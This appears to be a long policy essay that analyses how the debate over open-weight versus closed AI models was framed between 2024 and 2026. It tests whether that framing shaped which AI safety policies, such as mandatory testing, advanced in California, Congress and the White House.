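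The study covers few newspapers, all from countries with leading AI developers. Paris and colleagues suggest that newspapers in countries that depend on models built elsewhere might frame openness differently. They add that *China Daily* is not independent and is written for foreigners, so it may differ from the Chinese-language press. The researcher who did the initial coding knew French and American media better than Chinese media. The study measured what newspapers printed, not what readers believed. It ended more than a year before the hacking tests and the Hugging Face breach of 2026, events that may have brought more attention to the risks.

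### How "free software" became "open source"

The term "open source", which dominates this coverage, began as a deliberate reframing of free software. In January 1998 the software company Netscape announced that it would release the source code of its web browser. On 3 February a group from the free software movement met in Palo Alto, California, to discuss how to use the opportunity, and adopted the new name. Paris and colleagues describe it as a way to shed the connotations of free software. Bruce Perens and Eric Raymond founded the Open Source Initiative later that month.

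In Entman's terms, free software campaigners defined the problem as users' lack of control over the programs they depended on. They blamed proprietary licences for this and considered it unjust. Promoters of open source talked instead about software that was expensive and unreliable because too few people could examine and improve it. Both groups wanted much the same remedy, which was source code under licences that let people use, alter and share it. The open source frame gave businesses a reason to accept that remedy without agreeing that their own products were unethical.

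In his 2013 essay *The Meme Hustler*, the critic Evgeny Morozov blames the publisher Tim O'Reilly for emptying debates about technology of meaning, and counts "open source" among the vague terms O'Reilly spread. In a passage that szoth (2019) posted on the technology site LWN, in *Business models and open source*, Morozov cites O'Reilly's advice to promote openness for its competitive advantages and not as "a moral crusade". Morozov asks the reader to replace "openness" with "human rights" in that advice, and concludes that the campaign for openness was politically toothless from the start.

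Kuhn (2013), in *The Punditocracy of Unelected Technocrats*, urged people to read Morozov's essay to the end. Kuhn had campaigned for free software for years and met many "spin doctors", including O'Reilly, who presented themselves as advocates of software freedom. A hostile reply, *Quick Notes to that Turd of an Article*, objects that Morozov was 14 in 1998 and drew on the same echo chamber he criticised. It also points out that O'Reilly was already well known for technical manuals that a generation of programmers had relied on. Neither point settles whether the new name changed what people argued about.

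The newspaper study gives Morozov some support. Only two of the 92 definitions included use without restriction, and ten included being able to study or inspect the system, whereas 47 described it as free or free to use. But 42 of the 223 articles named some form of autonomy as a benefit, such as escaping the control of large firms or keeping data away from third parties. Questions about users' freedom still came up, though about half as often as innovation. These figures can't show how reporters would have written if the 1998 meeting had chosen another name. The licences also preserved much of what the campaigners wanted, whatever people called them.

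Paris and colleagues recommend that journalists use "open weight" for models such as Llama 3 and DeepSeek R1, because the term doesn't imply that the developer has released code or data it has withheld. It is more accurate than "open source" and makes openwashing harder. But it also implies nothing about users' rights, and a company that uses it may face fewer questions about its licence and training data than one that calls its model open source.

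### Five recurring frames

The arguments of 2024 to 2026 draw again and again on five frames. Speakers often combine them.

| Frame | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as software | Closed systems are costly and less secure | Companies keep their work secret | Sharing has proved itself | Publish, as Linux's programmers do |
| Race with China | The United States may lose its lead | Slow rules at home, or copying abroad | National leadership comes first | Publish American models, or punish copying |
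| Freedom from monopoly | A few companies control AI | They withhold their models | Concentrated power is dangerous | Spread AI widely |
| Weapons proliferation | Attackers gain new abilities | Developers publish without control | Publishing is reckless | Keep dangerous models closed |
| Self-interested regulation | Rules keep out competitors | Leading companies lobby for them | Their warnings are insincere | Reject the rules |

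### AI as software

Mark Zuckerberg's open letter of July 2024, which accompanied the release of Llama 3.1, relied heavily on an analogy with Linux. Zuckerberg argued that open models would overtake closed ones, just as the free operating system had beaten the proprietary versions of Unix. Gruber (2024), a technology writer who quoted the letter at length, was not sure how good the analogy was.

Comparing Llama to Linux is accurate for people who want to use a model, because anyone can run or adapt either one without depending on a single seller. The comparison is less accurate for how each improves. Thousands of programmers send their changes back to one shared Linux kernel, whereas people who fine-tune Llama produce thousands of separate models, and only Meta can train the next Llama.

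The analogy also suggests that publishing files makes a project open. Participants in a workshop described in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) often thought that weights alone gave people too little if data and computing power stayed closed. They also wanted outsiders to share in decisions about a system, which publishing files doesn't let them do.

Zuckerberg returned to the software frame in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, arguing that widely used open source systems have proved more secure because more people find their faults and install the repairs. The essay cites Hugging Face as a company that relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities after an attack. Hugging Face's own disclosure, however, describes using GLM-5.2 to work out what the intruder had done. That is still a point in favour of open models, but it is not evidence that they repair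 software.

### A race with China

The race frame can support opposite policies. In passages of the 2026 essay quoted by PPC Land, a marketing news site, Zuckerberg uses it to argue for speed. He warns that delaying American releases by even a month could endanger the country's leadership, and calls a two-month lead "incredibly valuable". Publishing a model's weights would seem to give such a lead away. In the 2024 letter, he had addressed this by saying that no single model gave its maker a massive advantage over the next best. In the 2026 essay, he promises to release "some" open models "soon", which leaves Meta free to withhold models that give it a lead.

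Officials have used the same frame to call for punishment. After the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "open source is not open season on American IP", according to Truth on the Market. Bessent was talking about distillation that amounted to theft. Zuckerberg's essay treats distillation as an example of the principle that people may learn from anything they can observe. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had distilled its new Glimmer models from its own closed Muse Spark, so the company had reason to take a friendlier view of the technique.

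In August 2026 David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, opposed a federal agency for AI partly because China would not accept the same constraints. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content.

The frame has some basis, because countries gain influence when others build on their models. But it treats everyone outside the two countries as something for one side or the other to win. It also largely leaves out harms that don't depend on which country made the model, such as criminals using one to encrypt a hospital's records.

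### Freedom from monopoly

Zuckerberg opens his essay by asking whether a few institutions will control superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than any human, or whether it will be "a tool that empowers everyone". He supports the second answer with thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but the courts would be fairer than they are today if everybody had one. Similarly, one person with superhuman hacking skill could break into almost anything, but if everyone had that skill, they would secure their systems.

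PPC Land points out that the essay leaves out the intermediate case, where access is broad but unequal. That is the most likely outcome under Meta's own plan, which would give everyone a free version and auction additional computing. A rich litigant could then buy more of the superintelligent lawyer's time than a poor litigant could.

The essay's main remedy, a personal AI agent for everyone, is also less open than its description of the problem suggests. If Meta runs these agents on its own machines, billions of people could use its models, but Meta would keep the weights and much of the power that the essay warns against. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, calls the essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy".

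Meta's view of openness as a remedy for concentrated power has changed twice. In 2024, Zuckerberg wrote that open source was necessary for a positive AI future, partly because it would stop a few companies from concentrating power. By July 2025, he was urging caution about what to publish and, as Fortune (2025) reported, warning that AI could become a force for "replacing large swaths of society". A year later, he was again promising open models. He expressed fear of concentrated power in all three statements.

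Critics answered this frame in different ways. According to Kahn, Amodei agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power but said open models only partly help, because people still need computing power to train and run them. Widder, Whittaker and West had made much the same objection. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, argued that open weights discourage investment in new models and would end in "full AI communism", with the state supplying AI as a public service. Truth on the Market replied that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. Fortune (2026) quoted Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, who rejected the choice and asked governments to pause the development of advanced AI. He thought the problem was what companies were building, and that sharing it more evenly would not solve that.

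### Weapons proliferation

Some of the newspaper articles compared opening an AI system to opening the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The comparison highlights that nobody can recall published weights, which treating models as software tends to hide. But it describes a whole technology by its most dangerous possible use. Most of the models people download are small enough for a laptop, and few have any plausible military value. The comparison also leaves out defenders, who can use a model's hacking ability to repair their own systems.

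Developers of closed models sometimes frame release as dangerous themselves. In June 2026 EFF said that Anthropic had added to public anxiety by initially calling its Mythos model too dangerous for general release. EFF thought regulators should look past such hype, and argued that Mythos was not dangerous enough to justify special export controls because other developers were already closing the gap. That argument weakens the case for singling out one company, but it does less to show that the model's abilities are harmless, since several models could pose the same danger.

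Zuckerberg accepts that AI can be used as a weapon but draws the opposite conclusion about who should have it. He expects the police and the military to keep ahead of criminals because they will have more computing power. He is less certain about biology, where he says history offers little guide to how likely an attack is, and he proposes changing course if harmful examples emerge. A company could do that with a hosted model, but not with weights it had already published.

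### Regulation as self-interest

The 2024 letter said that other companies, unlike Meta, were in the business of selling access to models, and that this was one reason they lobbied against open source. In 2026 Sacks made a stronger version of the charge, accusing Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning here the use of fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Sacks called the result a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers and vehicles, and predicted long queues of models awaiting approval.

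Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to propose rules that burden frontier developers more than small ones. Several rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a certain level. Kahn agreed with Amodei on this point, noting that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. Kahn conceded that large chains probably find the rules easier to follow, but said the public is better off with food safety laws than without them.

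Closed developers stand to gain from limits on open models, which is a good reason to check their evidence. Asking who profits can't replace that check, because a company can profit from a warning that is true. People also usually ask the question of only one side, though companies that favor openness have commercial interests too. Meta could publish models without undercutting its revenue, according to the 2024 letter, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. The accusations and denials over the technology companies' open letter of July 2026 followed the same pattern.

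### What word counts can show

In June 2026 the *Financial Times* analysed official statements, social media posts and articles from that year by Anthropic and Amodei, and by OpenAI and Sam Altman. It found that five in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words related to risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI (Ars Technica, *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban*, 2026).

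Anthropic used about 50 such terms per 10,000 words and OpenAI about six, which is good evidence that the two companies emphasised different things. The count does not show whether Anthropic exaggerated or OpenAI said too little. A company that publishes many product announcements will also have a lower rate than one that publishes long policy essays, even if both discuss danger equally often. And "risk" counts the same in a warning as in a boast about having reduced it. Entman criticised this kind of counting in 1993 because it treats every word as equally noticeable and ignores how the words combine into a frame.

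PPC Land's word counts for the Meta essay show that counting words can miss a frame. In 6,542 words, "balance of power" appears 23 times, and "advertising", the source of most of Meta's income, never appears. Those counts fit the essay's argument and what it omits. But "China" appears only twice, both times in remarks about building infrastructure, so counting that word would miss the race frame, even though a whole section concerns American leadership over foreign rivals.

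The *Financial Times* comparison attracted attention because it came soon after Washington had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, and some technologists blamed the company's own warnings. The count cannot establish that the warnings led to the ban, because Anthropic differed from OpenAI in more than its vocabulary and had just released the models concerned. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) gave a different reason, saying that the company had damaged the government's trust by how it handled vulnerabilities in Fable 5. Years of warnings may have made officials more likely to see Fable 5 as a threat, but showing this would require evidence of how they reached the decision.

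## Does the framing decide which policies are considered?

The question a legislator asks affects which policies come up. A legislator who asks "Should we allow open models?" will hear from people who favour them, oppose them or would attach conditions. Mandatory testing, which could apply to any capable model, open or closed, will come up if the legislator asks how to find out what a model can do before the public gets it.

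This difference suggests the hypothesis that when people frame a debate as open versus closed, policies that do not depend on that choice, such as mandatory testing, staged release and public computing, get less official attention. A policy gets official attention if someone in government puts it in a bill or an order, or holds a vote on it.

The strong form of the hypothesis is that the framing keeps such policies off the agenda. A weaker form is that it delays or distorts them, for example by leading officials to apply a general policy to only one kind of model.

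### What would test the hypothesis

Most policy proposals fail, so a policy's failure alone doesn't show that the framing decides which policies are considered. That hypothesis gains support if an expert-backed policy stalls while officials argue about openness and advances once they describe the problem differently, or if officials treat open and closed models differently when the risks give them no reason to. It loses support if expert-backed policies advance while the argument about openness is most intense, or if they fail for unrelated reasons. The policies under consideration may also produce the framing. If a government is already considering a ban on open models, people will argue for or against open models.

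To separate these possibilities, researchers could give legislative staff the same facts about a new model, ask half whether to restrict open models and the other half how to reduce the model's risks, and count the policies each group proposes. They could also compare governments that faced the same models but described the issue differently.

Research on other subjects supports both sides. In *The Decline of the Death Penalty and the Discovery of Innocence* (2008), Frank Baumgartner, Suzanna De Boef and Amber Boydstun linked a fall in American death sentences to news coverage that increasingly focused on wrongly convicted people. James Druckman's experiments in *Political Preference Formation* (2004) found that framing effects shrank or disappeared when people met competing frames. The argument over open models has several competing frames, so Druckman's result suggests that no single frame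 is likely to control the debate. But Druckman measured people's preferences among given options, while the hypothesis concerns which options officials consider.

The European Union is a rough comparison. Its legislators also argued about openness and gave open models some exemptions, but the AI Act still requires developers to test the most powerful models whether or not they publish the weights. This counts against the strong form of the hypothesis but doesn't rule out the weaker one, because nobody knows what the EU would have passed if legislators had debated the Act without the word "open".

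### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from very large AI models. The version that the legislature passed in August covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million, whether open or closed. Their developers would have had to:

- write and follow a safety plan;
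- be able to shut the model down;
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
- keep the model from the public if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

Open-source developers objected that nobody can shut down a copy on someone else's computer or control how a stranger fine-tunes it. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued in *Fortune* that August that a mandatory "kill switch" would make programmers reluctant to build on models that might disappear.

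By then Wiener had changed that part of the bill so that a developer had to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled. Another amendment made anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model responsible for the result. In August, legislators also removed a proposed agency and the criminal penalties, and lowered the standard of care. They kept a board to oversee the rules and reserved one of its seats for a member of the open-source community.

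The amendments did not fully answer the objection. The original developer remained responsible for versions that cost less than $10 million to fine-tune, and removing a model's safeguards costs far less than that. A company that published a dangerous model would therefore have had to show that it had taken reasonable care over copies it could not control. Describing the bill differently would not have resolved this conflict with open release.

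Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings. These objections were not based on openness, but he may have had other reasons, since many companies had lobbied him. Those companies did not split according to whether their models were open or closed either. Meta opposed the bill, but so did OpenAI and Google, whose best models are closed. Anthropic, which had asked for many of the August amendments, thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

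Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice on a replacement. Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. The group reported in June 2025 and stressed transparency. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which likewise covers open and closed models.

| Measure | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
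|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes, for copies the developer controls | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |

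Several policies that do not depend on openness therefore became law a year after a dispute in which openness was one of the most prominent themes. This is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the hypothesis. The weaker form fits better, because the measures that were dropped included the two that had most alarmed open-source developers. But ordinary bargaining also explains this pattern, since legislators kept what companies would tolerate, and closed developers disliked the stricter duties too.

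### The dispute of July 2026

Two years later, the Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four earlier attempts in 2025. The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese AI companies to the Entity List and drafted rules against their models under its supply-chain powers. Two security offices considered a public warning, and the White House considered making American hosting companies liable for security breaches. Officials who opposed regulation stopped all four.

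By July 2026 some of those officials had left, and Moonshot had just unveiled Kimi K3. Axios reported on 20 July that momentum for a ban was growing again, though its sources disagreed about how far the government would go. One expected pressure through purchasing rules and public campaigns, and another described a plan to publicise the models' security weaknesses and encourage American alternatives. An anonymous source, who named no company, also said that leading AI companies or their allies had approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models.

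Members of Congress were working on a different proposal, a bill to require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, as *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on 23 July. The text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is dated 22 July, two days before the technology companies published their open letter.

Nvidia's version of the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's version of the letter (2026).

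The signatories begin with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, who challenged the belief that software would advance only under tight company control. They say the United States "now faces a similar choice". They argue that open weights spread AI through the economy, strengthen competition and give customers control over their data. They concede that developers cannot control published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they reject prohibition because defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They add that relying "solely on closed models" creates a few single points of failure.

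These passages present a choice between a ban and freedom to publish, or between open models and dependence on closed ones. A government could reject both a ban and sole reliance on closed models and still require tests before release. The signatories come close to this idea when they praise evaluation and ask for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". But protections that wait for harm would come too late for weights that are already published.

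The letter does not mention China, although it was a response to reports of a ban on Chinese models. The omission let the signatories defend open models in general, which the administration also supported, without having to defend Moonshot. Just Security says the signatories asked for continued access to foreign models "with proportionate safeguards", but those words are not in the text that Nvidia and Microsoft published.

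### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign the letter. On 27 July Amodei replied on Anthropic's website to critics who thought the company wanted a ban for commercial reasons. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, help competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. He doubted that broad access favours defenders, and disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

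Amodei mainly argued that a ban would not address either of his two largest worries. The first is that an authoritarian government might build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military dominance or repression. Whether that government published the weights would not matter, and its most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret for its army. The second is that people might use a capable model for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the model might not act as intended. Amodei thinks open weights may increase this risk, but barring American businesses from using them would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

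He proposed stricter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation to address the first worry, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models to address the second. He wanted to use test results to determine whether open models are more dangerous, instead of assuming the answer in a rule. He acknowledged that the testing would have to be global, which would require China's agreement.

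The table compares what the two sides asked for.

| Policy | The letter | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on open weights | Opposed | Opposed |
| Distillation | Protect ordinary uses; act against unlawful copying by targeted means | Act against industrial-scale copying by targeted means |
| Computing power for startups and researchers | Requested | Not mentioned |
| Shared datasets and evaluation tools | Requested | Not mentioned |
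| Stricter chip controls | Not mentioned | Requested |
| Mandatory tests before release | Not requested | Requested for open and closed models |
| Staged release or downloads for approved users | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Disclosure of training data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| A public say in release decisions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The two sides agreed on more than the accusations suggested. They both opposed a ban and preferred targeted action on distillation, and Amodei did not object to the request for public computing. Their largest policy disagreement was over mandatory tests.

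The last three rows give the hypothesis some support. Experts had proposed these policies for years, and they are among the main alternatives to simply publishing or withholding a model, yet neither side asked for them. Amodei came closest by mentioning research on removable modules. But the omission also has a simpler explanation, which is that companies rarely volunteer to disclose their training data or share their decisions with the public, whatever the question.

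### From letters to bills

On 28 July, employees of AI companies published another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 signatures, including Amodei's and that of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter concerned how fast companies develop AI, whether or not they release it, so the debate that summer was not only about whether models should be open or closed.

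The White House's voluntary review framework nonetheless covers only closed models, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Review before release matters more for open models, because they cannot be recalled. The exclusion of open models is the best evidence for the weaker form of the hypothesis.

In Congress, the July text of the FRONTIER Act instead sets duties by company size. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the figure California used. A developer would have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit if, over three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Independent organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would also assess companies with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion.

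The bill's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, which covers publishing its weights. If a developer first offers a model as a service and later releases the weights, the bill treats the release as a possible "substantial modification" that requires an assessment of catastrophic risk. Developers of open and closed models thus have the same basic duties, but releasing weights gets extra attention because it changes what people can do with the model.

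Basing duties on a company's size is an idea from outside the open-versus-closed debate. In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed regulating frontier developers as organisations once their annual spending on research or computing passed a certain level. The idea was in a federal bill thirteen months later, though the resemblance does not prove that the proposal influenced the bill.

Several other proposals for testing or legal duties followed:

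- **10 September:** OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules based on capability, including independent assessment and evaluation before deployment, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.
- **15 September:** Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. SB 1047 had contained a similar duty.
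- **16 September:** Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations asked the Senate for binding standards and mandatory independent audits.
- **7 October:** Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that included federal testing, as reported in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

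On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that senators might not introduce a joint bill before the November election. The same day, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord. The signatories included Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Zuckerberg's and Huang's companies had backed the July letter. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. These three promises concern how a company is run rather than how it releases its models.

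*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals before Congress as of 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the regulator limit how fast a model's capabilities grow. The power to limit capability growth addresses the concern raised in *Pacing the Frontier*, published only four months earlier.

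The table shows how far the main policies had advanced.

| Policy | Furthest stage by 4 December 2026 | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| General ban on Chinese open-weight models | Discussion within the administration | Openness and origin |
| Disclosure of companies' use of Chinese models | Discussion within the administration | Origin |
| Ban on government use of Chinese models | Order on DeepSeek; wider bans in bills | Origin |
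| Promotion of American open models | Bill advancing in Congress | Openness and origin |
| Government review before release | Voluntary framework | Closed models only |
| External auditors for frontier developers | Signed accord, with a deadline of 31 December | The company |
| Mandatory evaluation, with power to block a release | Three proposals in Congress | Mainly capability and company size |
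| Limits on remote use of American chips | Rule in force since 16 November | The customer's country |

Rules on testing therefore advanced while the argument about open weights was most intense, which counts heavily against the strong form of the hypothesis. But none had become law, and the one review process already in place did not cover open models.

Staged release and approved downloads made less progress. They do not appear in Hashim and colleagues' comparison of three bills, but a short summary of such long bills could easily omit them. A regulator with the power to approve releases could also require either one as a condition of approval, so officials can sometimes come to consider a policy as part of a broader one.

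### Commercial interest

Business interests explain some of what companies said. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, argues that everyone who opposed a ban had a business reason to. Some of Nvidia's largest customers, such as OpenAI, are designing their own chips, and users of open models could replace them as buyers. Replit builds its products on other companies' models and wants those models to be cheap. OpenAI had to work closely with the government before a recent model release and may have feared more such interference.

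Anthropic had interests too, since stricter chip controls and action against distillation would hinder some of its cheaper competitors even without a ban.

This explanation can be made to fit almost any behaviour. Google and OpenAI, like Anthropic, sell access to closed models, so a simple account of their interests predicts that they would not sign the letter. When they did sign, Forlini could point to a different interest. OpenAI's record is also hard to explain by its business model, which changed little. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models in 2023. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, signed the letter in July 2026 and asked for mandatory testing seven weeks later.

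Interests explain the exclusion of open models from the White House framework better than framing does. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Huang met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before officials presented the framework. The government has not published its reasons, so nobody outside it can tell whether officials excluded open models because of lobbying, a dislike of regulation or the way the question was framed in the July debate. Officials told companies that they might extend the framework to open models later, which suggests that they were aware of the option.

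### Rivalry with China

Most of the measures that advanced treat open models differently depending on their nationality. If the open-versus-closed framing had controlled policy, the government would have treated open models as one category. CTB with Zhou Zhou describe two examples. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would forbid federal agencies to buy or use AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on those models. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese developers, or models derived from them. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on a third bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

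The White House had made the same distinction in July, when its officials defended open weights in general while accusing Moonshot of theft (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). In November the administration was considering making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes this as a way to discourage the models' use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

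Rivalry also explains why some measures stalled. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. Officials had considered the policy, and the framing of the domestic debate had little to do with their decision to set it aside.

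A focus on China can also narrow the options. Testing only Chinese models would miss an equally dangerous American one, and banning government use of Chinese models would not stop criminals from using them. The American-versus-Chinese framing may therefore have been the more serious problem in Washington.

### A ban really was under discussion

The signatories of the July letter were responding to an existing choice between banning and allowing open models. Parts of the administration had tried four times to restrict Chinese open models, and the press was reporting a fifth attempt. People who face a possible ban have good reason to argue against it before discussing anything subtler. In this case, the policy that officials were considering led to the framing, the reverse of what the hypothesis claims.

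The earlier attempts also show that officials had thought of policies between a ban and no regulation. A proposal to make hosting companies liable for breaches reached the White House a year before the letter, but officials who feared stifling innovation defeated it.

Fear of a ban persisted after discussion of one had ended. On 2 December, when the leading proposals in Congress concerned evaluation, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). A group that keeps fighting a ban may take less part in deciding what evaluations should measure, or whether testers should first remove an open model's safeguards. The framing would then do real harm, but less than the hypothesis predicts.

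### Did Carnegie's common ground hold?

In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment tried to end the argument between the pro-open and anti-open camps. Bateman and colleagues signed a statement after several days of discussion in Bellagio, Italy. The signatories, who included people working at Anthropic, Meta and Hugging Face, concluded that it was "no longer accurate or productive" to describe release decisions as a fight between these camps. They set out seven points of emerging agreement and seventeen open questions.

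Besides agreeing to weigh the added risks and benefits of each model, the signatories held that open and closed models would coexist and that both had legitimate roles. They described openness as a range of values and practices, of which publishing weights is only one, and noted that a closed model from a transparent nonprofit might serve some of those values better than a poorly documented open one. They also wanted companies and governments to make release decisions consistently and explain them publicly.

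Much of the substance survived. In July 2026 Amodei, the other leading companies and the White House all spoke in favour of open models, though Amodei favoured only those without dangerous capabilities. Several bills are now based on the principle that more capable models need more rigorous evaluation.

The change in tone did not last. Sacks accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. The list of signatures became a test of loyalty, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* presented the one leading developer that had not signed as isolated. Agreement among 18 experts at a private meeting evidently did little to restrain companies once a ban seemed possible. The experts had written that they spoke only for themselves and were not committing their organisations to anything.

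Two of Bateman and colleagues' more specific recommendations were not followed. They warned against conflating open models with open-source software, but the July letter relies on that comparison from its first paragraph. They also asked for transparent decisions, but the White House kept its review framework secret.

The largest gap in the consensus concerned China. The seven points mention hostile states only as possible misusers of open models, and global developments appear only among the open questions. In 2024 the signatories could see that Western companies made most release decisions. Nothing they agreed on would help an official decide, two years later, whether American companies should build on a Chinese model that was cheaper than its American rivals and nearly as good.
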